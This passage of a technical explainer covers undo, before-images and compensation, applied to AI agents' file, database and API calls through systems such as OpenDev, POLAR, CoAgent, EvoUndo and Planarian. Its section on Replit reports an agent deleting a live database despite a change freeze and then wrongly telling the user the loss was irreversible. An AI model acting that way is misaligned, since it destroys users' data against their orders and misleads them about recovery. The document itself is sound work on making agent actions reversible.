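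Most programs empty the redo list when the user makes a new edit. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (2024) explains that otherwise, if a user undid one edit, then made another and undid that too, redo could lead to either edit, and the history would become a tree. Emptying the list avoids this choice, but the user can no longer redo the first edit.

### How inexact inverses drift

Errors can accumulate when a program repeatedly runs a command and its inexact inverse. Suppose a drawing program stores widths as whole pixels and drops any fraction. When a user shrinks a 99-pixel-wide shape by 10%, the program gets 89.1 and stores 89. To undo this, it divides 89 by 0.9, gets 98.9 and stores 98.

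If the user redoes and undoes the change again, the width falls to 97. It loses a pixel each round until it reaches 90, where the calculation is exact. After nine rounds, the shape is 9 pixels narrower than at the start, although the user has undone every change.

Saving the width, 99, in a memento prevents this drift. The program restores the saved width instead of calculating it from the current one, so an error in one round cannot carry over into the next. Forward undo also prevents drift because it starts from the saved base each time.

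### Memory for 500 edits

Suppose a document stays at 1 MB (a million bytes) while a user makes 500 edits. Each edit replaces 100 bytes with 100 others. A program could keep the history in three ways:

- **Full copies.** It copies the document before each edit.
- **Changed fragments.** It saves the 100 old bytes, plus 20 bytes for their position and length.
- **Copies and commands.** It copies the document before every 50th edit, starting with the first, and stores each edit as a command with its 100 new bytes and 20 bytes for the position and length.

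The table leaves out the current document, which all three methods need.

| | Memory | To undo edit 500 | To return to the state after edit 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 500 MB | Restore one copy | Restore one copy |
| Changed fragments | 0.06 MB | Write back one fragment | Write back 370 fragments |
| Copies and commands | 10.06 MB | Restore one copy, rerun 49 commands | Restore one copy, rerun 30 commands |

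Fragments are the best choice here, but that depends on the size of the edits. If the document were a 1 MB picture and each edit adjusted the colour of every pixel, the fragments would also take up 500 MB. The third method would still need only about 10 MB, because a command such as "increase brightness by 5%" is short however many pixels it changes.

A program can also keep every version without copying the whole document each time. Placemark's *How we implement undo/redo to make maps fearlessly* mentions structural sharing, in which versions share the parts that did not change. Suppose the program divides the document into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bytes, and each version is a list of 8-byte references to blocks. An edit inside one block then adds a 1,000-byte block and an 8,000-byte list to the history, so 500 such edits add 4.5 MB.

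The number of undo steps is also a design choice. According to the Waterloo slides, VS Code starts a new step at each space or command, Microsoft Word only at a command, and Google Docs at a command or after a pause. By these rules, typing 500 words without using a command creates about 500 steps in VS Code and one in Word.

### Inverse patches

Writing a reversing procedure for every command is a lot of work. Course notes from San Jose State University consider a framework that instead copies the whole model (the program's data) before each command. The copy includes data that the program could recompute, such as the totals in a spreadsheet. With a memento, the model can save only the data that the program could not recompute.

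A program can also generate the inverse automatically. It can compare the old and new states and store the differences, as esveo's *Undo, Redo, and the Command Pattern* describes. The differences usually take less memory than a copy of the state, but finding them takes time. The JavaScript library Immer avoids the comparison by tracking changes as a program makes them. It can return a patch, which describes the change, and an inverse patch, which reverses it.

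For a change to contact 7823's phone number, Immer's patch would be "replace phone with 555-0199", and the inverse patch would be "replace phone with 555-0100". The programmer doesn't have to write an undo procedure, but the inverse patch still contains a before-image, the old number. Immer can produce it only because the old state is in memory when the change happens.

### Undoing one earlier step

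Ordinary undo is linear, so a user who wants to reverse the third-last step must also reverse the last two. Selective undo reverses one earlier step and keeps the later ones. Berlage (1994), in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects*, notes that an earlier action may not make sense in a later state. For instance, a program can't restore the colour of a circle that the user has since deleted. Berlage's mechanism applies a reversed copy of the command to the current state, if that is meaningful, without considering the steps in between.

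*Baseline* (2025) defines the goal differently, as the state that would exist if the step had never happened but all later ones had. Stored old values do not always produce that state. Suppose a user paints a white circle red and then blue:

| Step | Colour afterwards | Before-image |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paint it red | Red | White |
| 2. Paint it blue | Blue | Red |

Suppose step 1 paints a white circle red and step 2 paints it blue. If the user undoes only step 1, the circle should stay blue, since step 2 would have painted it blue anyway, but restoring the before-image of step 1 would turn it white. If the user then undoes step 2 as well, the circle should be white, but the before-image of step 2 is red, the color painted by the step already undone.

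The method in *Baseline* first computes the inverse from the state before the unwanted step, then adjusts it for the later steps. A later write to the same place overrides the inverse, so undoing step 1 has no effect on the blue circle. If step 1 had moved the circle 10 pixels to the right, undoing it would still move the circle 10 pixels to the left, because painting does not affect its position.

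*Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* takes another approach for data that several people edit. Each user can undo only their own writes. The undo operation contains only the identifier of an earlier write, not the old value, so the program searches the history for the value that write replaced. If Ann paints the white circle red, Bob paints it blue and Ann presses undo, the circle becomes white, whereas the rule in *Baseline* would leave it blue.

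The search works because the value a write replaces is usually the argument of the previous write. A command log that is complete enough can therefore supply before-images for simple overwrites. The agent's log could not supply "555-0100" because it began after someone had entered that number.

A program that stores full copies can also use them for selective undo. *Selective undo of editing operations performed on data objects* (Baer, 2011), a patent assigned to Microsoft, describes comparing the current state with a stored earlier one and applying the differences to the earlier state, except those made by the unwanted edit. If an agent deleted a paragraph and a colleague then corrected a date elsewhere, the program would start from the old copy, which still has the paragraph, and add the corrected date. The two edits are harder to separate if they changed the same sentence.

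Selective undo is difficult in paintings because strokes cover one another. In *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications*, Myers, Lai and colleagues present a program called Aquamarine and show a painting from which a user has removed only the brushstroke for the nose. Forward undo suits this task because a program can repaint the picture from its base without that stroke. Users may also want to undo a group of changes. *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* describes how they can select operations by part of the document or by time period, which would be useful for removing an agent's work from a single afternoon.

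### The operation log in OpenDev

The coding agent OpenDev applies these ideas to files. Each record in its log combines a command's type and target with the file's earlier content. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes how OpenDev undoes the latest operation. It deletes a file it had created, writes back the old content of one it had modified, or restores one it had deleted. The records do not include the new content, so they cannot support redo on their own.

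OpenDev keeps the last 50 records in memory and discards older ones. Bui, its developer, reports that users rarely need to go back more than about a dozen operations. But if an agent renames a function in 80 files, with one operation per file, OpenDev can restore only the last 50. The cap also doesn't limit memory very well, because it counts records instead of bytes. Fifty records take up 100 KB if each holds a 2 KB file, but 50 MB if each holds a 1 MB file.

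OpenDev also writes the records to a file on disk, but if a write fails, it logs the failure and lets the agent continue. A database that follows the write-ahead rule would hold back the change instead. If OpenDev crashes after such a failure, the in-memory list is lost and the file is missing the record that couldn't be written.

The log covers only changes that the agent makes through OpenDev's file tools. A shell command such as `npm install`, which installs software packages, may rewrite `package-lock.json` without creating a record. OpenDev therefore also keeps a hidden Git repository, separate from the user's own. At each step that modifies files, it stores a snapshot of the project there, and undo restores the files that differ from the snapshot.

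Bui's description of these snapshots does not support his claim that they make all changes to the file system reversible. OpenDev takes snapshots only of the project's directory, and they omit files that Git is configured to ignore, which often include build output and local settings with passwords. A scheduled cleanup prunes old data after seven days, so older snapshots may be unavailable. Neither mechanism records changes to a database server or an online service, so an agent needs tools with a built-in capture step for those changes.

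## API and tool calls with no inverse in their arguments

An agent usually changes an online service through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests that outside programs can send. Many of these requests overwrite or delete data that their arguments don't include. The table sorts common requests by what their arguments leave out. Its last column lists the minimum a log must hold to reverse each one: the arguments alone, the arguments and the result, or a before-image as well.

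| Request | Example | What the arguments leave out | Record that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Amazon S3, `PutObject` | Whether the name was in use, and the old contents | Before-image |
| Partial update | Google Calendar, `events.patch` | The old values of the changed fields | Before-image of those fields |
| Deletion | Stripe, delete a customer | Everything but the identifier | Before-image, and then only in part |
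| Bulk change by condition | Elasticsearch, `_update_by_query` | Which items matched, and their old values | List of items, usually with before-images |
| Create-or-update | Salesforce, upsert | Whether the record existed, and its old values | Result if it was new, otherwise before-image |
| Replacement of a permission list | Google Cloud, `setIamPolicy` | Who had access before | Before-image, if the agent can still write it back |
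| Key rotation | Azure Storage, `regenerateKey` | The old key | None |

HTTP's PUT method creates an item at an address or replaces whatever is already there. The HTTP standard requires a server to return code 201 if it created the item and 200 or 204 if it replaced one. Amazon's storage service S3 returns 200 in both cases, so the result doesn't show whether an upload destroyed an older file. A program can make an upload succeed only if the name is free, so that deleting the new file reverses the upload.

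A full replacement can also destroy fields that its arguments don't include. Suppose the customer database accepted PUT requests, and an agent sent a new version of contact 7823 containing only a phone number. The contact would lose its tags and credit. The before-image therefore has to cover the whole contact, even though the agent meant to change only one field.

A partial update in Google Calendar leaves omitted fields unchanged, but it replaces a list as a whole. An agent that tries to add a guest to a meeting by sending a list with only that guest removes everyone else. The response contains the updated meeting, so neither the arguments nor the result contains the old guest list.

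The search database Elasticsearch can run a script on every document that matches a query, and it returns the number of documents changed. If another program edits one of them during the run, Elasticsearch by default stops with an error but keeps the changes it has already made, so a failed call may still need to be undone.

Salesforce's upsert updates the record with a given key, or creates one if none exists. The response shows which happened, but by then an update has already overwritten the old values, so it is too late to save a before-image. The harness therefore has to look for the record before every upsert.

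`setIamPolicy` replaces the entire list of who may do what with a resource. A saved copy can restore the old list, but if the new list left out the agent, the agent no longer has permission to write the old one back. Someone who gained access by mistake may also have copied files before the old list was restored.

Even a complete before-image cannot reverse a key rotation. An Azure storage account has two access keys, and `regenerateKey` takes the name of one and gives it a new random value. A harness can read the old key first, but Azure has no request that sets a key to a chosen value, so someone has to give the new key to every program that used the old one. Saving the old key is also risky, because if the rotation fails, the log contains a working key.

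### What a stored copy cannot bring back

A harness that has saved a deleted record can usually only send its contents back in a request to create a new one. Suppose contact 7823 had 12 orders and 40 notes, and the database deletes a contact's notes along with the contact. The harness saved the contact itself and now re-creates it:

| | Before the deletion | After re-creation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, tags and credit | "555-0199", {vip}, 100 | The same |
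| Identifier | 7823 | 9003 |
| Date created | 4 March 2021 | Today |
| Orders linked to the contact | 12 | 0 |
| Notes | 40 | 0 |

The service assigns the identifier and the date, so the harness cannot choose them. The 12 orders still exist, but they either refer to contact 7823 or have lost their link, depending on how the database handles deletions. If the harness saved a list of these orders, it can link them to 9003. It cannot correct a link to the old contact in a colleague's bookmarks or another company's software.

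The notes were deleted by a cascade, a rule that deletes dependent records together with the record they belong to. To restore them, the harness would have had to follow the links and copy each note before the deletion. The re-created notes would also have new identifiers, so any existing links to them would break.

Deleting a customer in Stripe, a payment processor, also immediately cancels the customer's active subscriptions. A copy of the customer record lacks any data the API doesn't return. For example, Stripe shows only the last four digits of a saved card number, so the customer has to enter the card again.

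An apparent inverse can be inexact just because it doesn't restore an identifier. In *POLAR*, a paper on checking agents' tool calls before they run, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) give an example from a simulated airline. Booking the same flight again after cancelling a reservation produces a new reservation number, so they class the new booking as compensation.

### Emails, posts and payments

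Some effects reach people outside the system. If an agent emails a price list to the wrong customer, the sender can delete the message from the outbox, but the customer still has it.

Researchers disagree about how to classify such calls. Zhai and colleagues consider a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. But *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) lists emails and public posts as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi do the same for any content that an agent deliberately delivers to outsiders.

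The disagreement is mostly over which question to ask. Metere asks whether the software that runs the agent could restore the earlier state on its own, which is impossible once a message is in someone else's inbox. Zhai and colleagues ask whether a further action could lead to an acceptable state. Sending a correction may be acceptable for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked password, so under their test the class depends on the email's content as well as the tool.

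Zhai et al. and Yang et al. both treat settled payments as irreversible. In practice, how easily a payment can be undone depends largely on who received the money. A shop that charged a customer twice can issue a refund itself, but if an agent paid the wrong supplier by bank transfer, its owner may have to ask the supplier to send the money back.

A delay can make some of these calls reversible for a short time. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds, so the user cancels it before it is sent. Metere proposes a similar buffer for agents, which keeps file writes in memory until the software commits or discards them. This helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends.

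An undo can also send its own messages. When an agent moves a meeting in Google Calendar, a setting in the request determines whether the guests receive an email. Moving the meeting back restores the calendar, but the guests may have received two emails, one for each move. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications when they classify a tool, and they acknowledge that a stricter reviewer could classify the tool differently.

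### Compensation and sagas

Where exact restoration is impossible, the usual fallback is compensation. Database researchers developed it for transactions that take a long time and hold up shorter ones that need the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, which they called a saga. Each one commits separately, and other transactions can run in between. For each Tᵢ that may need undoing, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, Cᵢ. The database then guarantees one of two outcomes:

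- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if everything succeeds
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the saga fails after step j

Suppose an agent arranges a trip in three steps:

| Step | Compensation | What the compensation leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a seat | Cancel the reservation | Another traveller may have found the flight full |
| Book a hotel room | Cancel the booking | A $20 fee |
| Charge the customer's card | Refund the charge | Two entries on the card statement |

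If the bank declines the card, the agent cancels the hotel room and then the seat. The failed charge needs no compensation because it had no effect.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also give an airline example, in which the compensating transaction cancels a seat by subtracting one from the number of reservations. As with the shared bank balance, this preserves changes other people have made since. Writing back the old number would erase them.

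The agent must also record whatever the compensating call will need. Canceling the seat requires the reservation number that the airline returned in the first step, just as removing Bo requires the number 9001.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) describes a method that leaves in place the effects of transactions that have already used the unwanted data. It guarantees only that the database ends in a consistent state, which may differ from the one it would have reached without the mistake. For example, if an agent halves a price and ten customers order before anyone notices, compensation can restore the price but leaves the ten orders in place. Replaying the day's commands without the price change would instead charge those customers the full price, which they never agreed to pay.

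The compensation may itself fail, for instance because the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. The agent then has to try again later or ask a person to resolve the problem. The order of the steps can reduce this risk. Zhai and colleagues recommend deferring irreversible steps, so the agent should buy a nonrefundable plane ticket after the hotel has confirmed the room.

Yang and colleagues built compensation into TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows the user which steps it can and cannot restore. It succeeded in 4 of 6 trials that required restoring an earlier state. Two simpler agents using the same model failed every trial, 3 for one and 5 for the other, but neither had a restore function, so the comparison shows little about how well TaskVM's works.

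### When the service keeps the before-image

Many services save earlier data themselves, so the harness does not have to. For example, an API request that marks a Google Drive file as trashed leaves its contents on Google's servers for 30 days. The harness can reverse this request from its arguments by clearing the mark. The separate request `files.delete` skips the trash, so its arguments are not enough to reverse it.

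Amazon S3 keeps old versions of files if the owner has turned on versioning. An upload under an existing name then creates a new version and returns its identifier, and the old version stays available. An ordinary deletion adds a marker that hides the file, and removing the marker makes the file visible again. A log of arguments and results is therefore enough to reverse an upload or a deletion. Without versioning, the harness would need a copy of the file.

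A service's own restore function can also work better than restoring from a copy held by the harness. A file restored from the trash in Google Drive keeps its identifier, so links to it work again. Services can do this because they never removed the record, similar to how databases mark a deleted row as invalid until the transaction commits.

An operator should check the limits of these functions in advance. The service deletes old data after a set time, and an agent with broad permissions may be able to empty the trash or delete old versions. Some services can only restore a whole database, which also removes everyone else's later changes. Replit's coding agent builds and hosts applications. According to the company's help page *Data recovery*, users can return a development database to a saved checkpoint, or a production database (the one real customers use) to an earlier point in time.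 On the Core plan, the history for production databases goes back seven days.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database contained data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. PC Gamer reported that when Lemkin asked about a rollback, the agent replied that its command had dropped the tables and that this was irreversible.

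The agent was wrong. Lemkin most likely recovered the data from an earlier state that Replit had saved. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* quotes his post, which states that "the rollback did work". The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback to a checkpoint that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the company had backups and a one-click restore function, according to TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which probably means that he started the rollback himself, not that he rebuilt the data by hand.

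A log of the agent's commands could not have restored the dropped tables, so the agent's reply would have been correct if that log had been the only record. A list of restore points from the service would have been a better guide than the agent's reply.

According to the documentation quoted by The Stack, the rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own. After the incident, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, which reduces the chance that an agent working on the code will change live data.

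### A registry of 536 tools

Operators would like to know before a call whether they could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
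| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and keys | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something or has other effects that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

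Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in R4 and 15% are in R1. These shares come from draft labels for tools on 20 selected servers, so they don't measure how often agents' actions are irreversible in practice.

A call's class can depend on its arguments. A tool that the registry does not list counts as R4. An operator can lower a tool to R1 by arranging to save the prior state, but the harness must confirm the copy before each call. If the copy fails, the original class applies. Saving a private file cannot lower the class of a payment or a disclosure, because restoring the file would not undo either one.

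MCP has a simpler system, in which a server can attach hints to a tool that indicate whether it only reads data, whether it may destroy data and whether it interacts with the outside world. Under the specification, clients should not rely on hints from servers they do not trust. Waghmare and Sufi mapped these hints to their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that interact with the outside world became R4. Of the remaining tools, those that may destroy data became R3 and the rest became R1.

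For the 481 tools with verifiable hints, translating the hints into classes matched the registry in 363 cases and differed in 118, or 24.5%. The hints gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. No combination of hints translates to R2, because MCP has no hint for compensation, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison differed. If an operator required approval from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the registry would change the outcome for 61 tools, with 20 no longer needing approval and 41 newly needing it. The hints marked ten tools as read-only that the registry puts in R4.

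Such differences count against the hints only if the registry is right, and the evidence for that is weak. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. For 139 of those, he approved in batches ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

The sample overstates the disagreement across the whole registry because it included every tool in the small R1 and R2 classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives about 74% agreement. But of the 31 tools listed in the registry as restorable (R1), the review kept only one in that class and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. The reviewer's classifications and those in the registry were often based on different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change.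 The review also had errors, such as when the AI system proposed R0 for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

### Deriving a recovery sequence before the call

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues developed, does not give each tool a fixed class. Before a call, it searches for a sequence of tools that would undo the call in the current state. A person first describes how the tools in a field such as airline booking relate to one another, using five relations. Each relation has a score between 0 and 1, where w is the person's confidence in the description:

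| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the call | w |
| The same tool can reverse the call while a stated condition holds | w, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Another tool compensates for the call at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses up something for good | 0 |
| The effect leaves the system | 0 |

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks calls that score below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to change a passenger's luggage and then the flight. The luggage step scores 0.99. The flight step has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, so it scores 0.855. The sequence also scores 0.855, and POLAR allows it. If the agent also wanted to email a certificate, the sequence's score would fall to 0.

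A sequence of tools is still not a complete undo, because an argument such as the passenger's old flight may have to come from a before-image. POLAR reads the current state before the call, which would be a good time to save a before-image. Kang and colleagues describe each sequence as a hypothesis and did not run any of them to test whether it restored anything.

One experiment tested whether blocking calls with POLAR helped agents complete tasks. Six language models each served simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, and POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. With the airline, four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models did worse. With the retailer, one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked the retail tools for returns, exchanges and cancellations,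 which are hard to undo but which customers may legitimately want.

The search for recovery sequences may not have caused the gains. Kang and colleagues also tested a version of POLAR limited to exact inverses between tools. The airline's tools have none, so this version blocked almost every call that would change data. One model gained 0.087 with this version and 0.080 with the full system, each measured against its own baseline run. The difference is too small to favour either version, so blocking almost all changes may explain the gain just as well.

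## Capturing prior state before an agent's write

Reversing a call such as `set_phone` or `delete_contact` requires a copy of the old data, and someone has to arrange for that copy before the call runs. There are four places to make it:

| Point of capture | What it can save | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The harness reads the data before the call | Anything the agent's tools can read | Data the service doesn't return, and effects the harness did not expect |
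| A preparation step inside the tool | Whatever the tool's author decided the undo needs | Effects the author overlooked |
| A statement in the same database transaction | The full rows that the command is about to change | Tables that the statement doesn't copy, and anything outside the database |
| The service's own versioning | Data that the service never returns to outsiders | Data without versions, and versions that have expired |

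A read by the harness is the easiest to add, because neither the tool nor the service has to change. Before `set_phone(7823, "555-0199")`, the harness fetches contact 7823 and stores the result, as the write-ahead rule requires. But the harness has to determine from the arguments which data the call will change, which is easy for `set_phone` and hard for a shell command. *doover 0.1.0*, a small open-source tool, analyses each shell command an agent issues and copies the files at risk before the command runs. It has 66 rules for commands such as `rm` and `rsync --delete`, and it treats anything it can't fully analyse as potentially destructive.

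A harness can avoid this prediction by saving the whole working directory. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns a long-running agent to an earlier point. The system records each tool call's arguments and result, along with references to versions of the agent's files saved just before and just after the call. The record is therefore a command log with a before-image and an after-image attached. To go back, the system restores the saved files instead of rerunning the commands, but this can't restore a customer database on another company's server.

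Services could do more of this work themselves. *NaSh* (2025), a paper on a command shell that uses a language model, proposes that developers write an undo routine for each call their service offers. Each response would include what a client needs to start the undo, along with any limits, such as a deadline. If a travel service books a flight with a 24-hour cancellation window and a hotel room with a 2-hour window, it would report a deadline of 2 hours. A log of arguments and results would then be enough to request an undo, but this is a proposal for future services, and some calls would still have no undo.

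### CoAgent's three-part tools

CoAgent, the system for running several agents on the same data, puts the capture inside the tool. Lyu and colleagues divide every tool that changes something into three parts:

1. `prepare` runs immediately before the change and saves everything the undo will need in a temporary directory.
2. `exec` makes the change.
3. `reverse` is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state.

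For `DROP DATABASE foo`, `prepare` exports the table definitions and all the rows. `exec` then deletes the database, and `reverse` can rebuild it from the export. The tool's author has to write all three parts in advance.

CoAgent runs these reverse scripts while the agents are still working. It assigns the agents an order at the start, and the final state should match what they would have produced by working one at a time in that order. If the second agent changes a setting before the first agent gets to it, CoAgent may have to reverse the second agent's change, let the first agent make its own, and then reapply the second agent's.

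To detect such conflicts, CoAgent needs a list of what each call reads and writes, which Lyu and colleagues call its footprint. Each tool declares its footprint in advance because a call's arguments may not reveal it. For example, `kubectl apply` sends one configuration file, but Kubernetes may then change other parts of the cluster to match. The agent only fills in named slots, such as which service to scale, and CoAgent builds the request from them. This keeps the agent from naming an undeclared target, but it can't guarantee that the declaration covers everything the cluster does in response.

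An ordinary command shell has no footprints, so CoAgent's working agents don't use one. If they lack a tool, they ask a separate agent called the ToolSmith, which can read the target system but not change it. The ToolSmith writes the new tool, including its footprint, `prepare` and `reverse`. Over 71 maintenance tasks on a Kubernetes cluster, it built 25 tools and found an executable reverse for all twelve that changed data. A reverse script that runs may still not restore the earlier state exactly.

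The restricted agents completed 63 of the 71 tasks, while an agent with an unrestricted shell completed 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the growing list of tools, which gave the agents ideas about what to check. For instance, an agent that sees a tool called `list_service_ports` might think to compare port numbers.

Some calls, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be reversed. The tool's registration marks them as unrecoverable, and CoAgent refuses them until every agent earlier in the order has finished and committed. It then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. By then, no earlier agent can make a change that would require reversing the call. CoAgent still cannot undo a call that was itself a mistake.

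CoAgent also deletes the temporary directory when the agent's session commits, since it will not need to reverse anything after that. An operator who wants to be able to undo a mistake the next day would have to keep the saved data longer.

### EvoUndo's check on declared effects

A tool's author can leave something out of a declaration. *EvoUndo* describes a way to catch such omissions when agents modify their own harness, for example by changing a setting or installing a tool. Each modification comes with a capture program that saves prior values, a recovery program that uses them, and a declaration of what the modification affects.

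Suppose an agent raises the setting `timeout_sec` from 30 to 60. The capture program saves the 30 beforehand, and the recovery program writes it back.

Some of the information an undo needs doesn't exist until the modification runs. If the modification opens a network connection, for example, the system assigns an identifier to the connection only then. The recovery program therefore has three inputs:

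restored state = u(m(s), w(s), R)

Here, s is the state before the modification and m(s) is the state after it. The capture program saved w(s), u is the recovery program, and R is a receipt listing what the modification created. In the customer database, the receipt for `create_contact("Bo")` would contain the number 9001.

To check a declaration, EvoUndo runs the modification on a test state, compares the whole state before and after, and adds any effects that appear in a trace of the run. Every observed effect must be in the declaration. If the declaration lists only `timeout_sec` but the modification also replaces a tool, EvoUndo rejects it. Declaring extra effects doesn't help an agent, because the recovery program then has more to restore.

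The researchers tested this check by removing at least one real effect from each of 300 declarations. EvoUndo flagged all 300 and raised no false alarms on 300 complete declarations. These results apply only to the parts of the harness that EvoUndo models. The check does not cover outside services, and a harness usually can't test a call on a complete copy of another company's system first.

EvoUndo also tests whether recovery works from different starting states, because a program written for one state may fail in another. A modification must pass in all 10 states used for development and in at least 19 of the 20 states in each of two hidden sets.

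Language models often failed this test. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote 478 modifications that improved the harness, but 197 of them (41%) could not be reversed reliably, mainly because the language for writing capture and recovery programs had no commands for some kinds of data. For example, when an agent inserts a step at the front of a processing chain, the capture has to include the order of the existing steps. Given brief feedback on what had failed, the model repaired none of the 197 in the original language, but it repaired 180 after the researchers added commands for ordered lists, event listeners, files and network connections.

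Copying the affected values and restoring them worked better still. In 300 new tasks, the undo also had to preserve a later change to a different part of the harness. Restoring the copied values succeeded in all of them, while EvoUndo's recovery programs succeeded in 243. A model-written recovery program may therefore be worth using only where the harness can't copy and restore the affected values directly.

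### Recording whether the data existed

EvoUndo stores a flag with each saved value to record whether the key existed. The flag is needed because many programs return null (an empty value) both for a key that contains null and for a missing key.

Suppose a program waits 30 seconds by default if `timeout_sec` is missing, but waits forever if it is null. An agent sets it to 60, and someone later wants to undo this:

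| Before the write | Saved value | Did the key exist? | Correct undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| `timeout_sec` is 45 | 45 | Yes | Set it to 45 |
| `timeout_sec` is null | null | Yes | Set it to null |
| `timeout_sec` is missing | null | No | Delete the key |

Without the flag, the last two rows would be identical. An undo that always writes back the saved value would set a missing key to null, and the program would wait forever instead of 30 seconds.

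Some tools return the default when a key is missing, which makes a missing key even harder to distinguish from one that was set. If the default is 30, the harness saves 30 and writes back 30, and the program behaves as before. But if an administrator later changes the default to 20, the program keeps using 30 because the key is now set explicitly.

An undo that leaves an empty file where there had been none can keep a program from running, because some programs refuse to start if they find a lock file, even an empty one.

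### Planarian's database proxy

The harness could read a contact in the customer database before changing it, but a single transaction can copy and change the contact together. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a system that returns an agent's files, running programs and remote data to the same earlier moment. In the paper's example, an agent corrects a database and writes a report of its corrections to a local file. Restoring only the file would leave corrections in the database that the report no longer mentions.

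For files and programs, Planarian takes snapshots of the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment on the local machine. For the database, it places a proxy between the harness and the MCP server. The harness sends its requests to the proxy as if it were the server, and the proxy handles each request that changes data as follows:

1. It determines whether it can make the request reversible. If not, it refuses the request before anything reaches the database.
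2. It combines three SQL statements into one transaction. The first saves the before-image, the second is the agent's original statement, and the third records the keys of the affected rows.
3. It forwards the transaction to the MCP server.
4. If the transaction succeeds, it adds a compensating action to its undo log.

The compensating action depends on the kind of statement:

| Original statement | Record the undo uses | Compensating action |
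|---|---|---|
| `DELETE` | Before-image | Insert the old rows again |
| `UPDATE` | Before-image | Write the old values back |
| `INSERT` | Keys of the new rows | Delete the rows with those keys |

An insertion needs the third statement because the database may choose the new keys itself.

The database saves the before-image and runs the agent's statement in one transaction, so if either fails, it undoes both. A small gap remains because the proxy writes to its undo log only after the transaction succeeds. If the proxy crashes after the transaction but before writing the entry, the database will contain the saved rows, but the log will have no record of them.

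The proxy processes one request at a time, so the order of its log matches the order of the changes. To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for running calls to finish, freezes the sandbox and records the proxy's position in the sequence of calls. If a user returns to the snapshot taken after call 40 when the agent has already made calls 41 to 43, the proxy reverses 43, then 42, then 41, and Planarian restores the sandbox. The agent's transcript still describes the reversed changes, so Planarian gives the harness a rollback notice to add to it.

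If the database has built-in versioning, Planarian can use that instead of the proxy's method. Guo and colleagues name two such databases. Dolt has Git-like commands for reverting and merging data, and Neon can create separate branches of a PostgreSQL database.

### Deleting three contacts

Suppose an agent wants to remove a test entry from the customer database and runs `DELETE FROM contacts WHERE region = 'Northeast'`. Three contacts match the condition, and all of them are real customers. If this is the agent's 41st call, a proxy like Planarian's could send the following transaction, where `saved_41` and `keys_41` are empty tables created for the purpose:

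```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO saved_41
  SELECT * FROM contacts WHERE region = 'Northeast';
DELETE FROM contacts WHERE region = 'Northeast';
INSERT INTO keys_41
  SELECT id FROM saved_41;
COMMIT;
```

After the commit, `keys_41` contains 7830, 7841 and 7852, and `saved_41` contains the before-image:

| id | name | phone | credit | region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7830 | Dana | 555-0111 | 40 | Northeast |
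| 7841 | Eli | null | 0 | Northeast |
| 7852 | Fay | 555-0133 | 95 | Northeast |

A command log would contain the `DELETE` statement and perhaps the result, "3 rows deleted". It could supply only three of the fifteen values in the table, those in the last column.

To undo the deletion, the proxy inserts the saved rows:

```sql
INSERT INTO contacts (id, name, phone, credit, region) VALUES
  (7830, 'Dana', '555-0111', 40, 'Northeast'),
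  (7841, 'Eli',  NULL,       0,  'Northeast'),
  (7852, 'Fay',  '555-0133', 95, 'Northeast');
```

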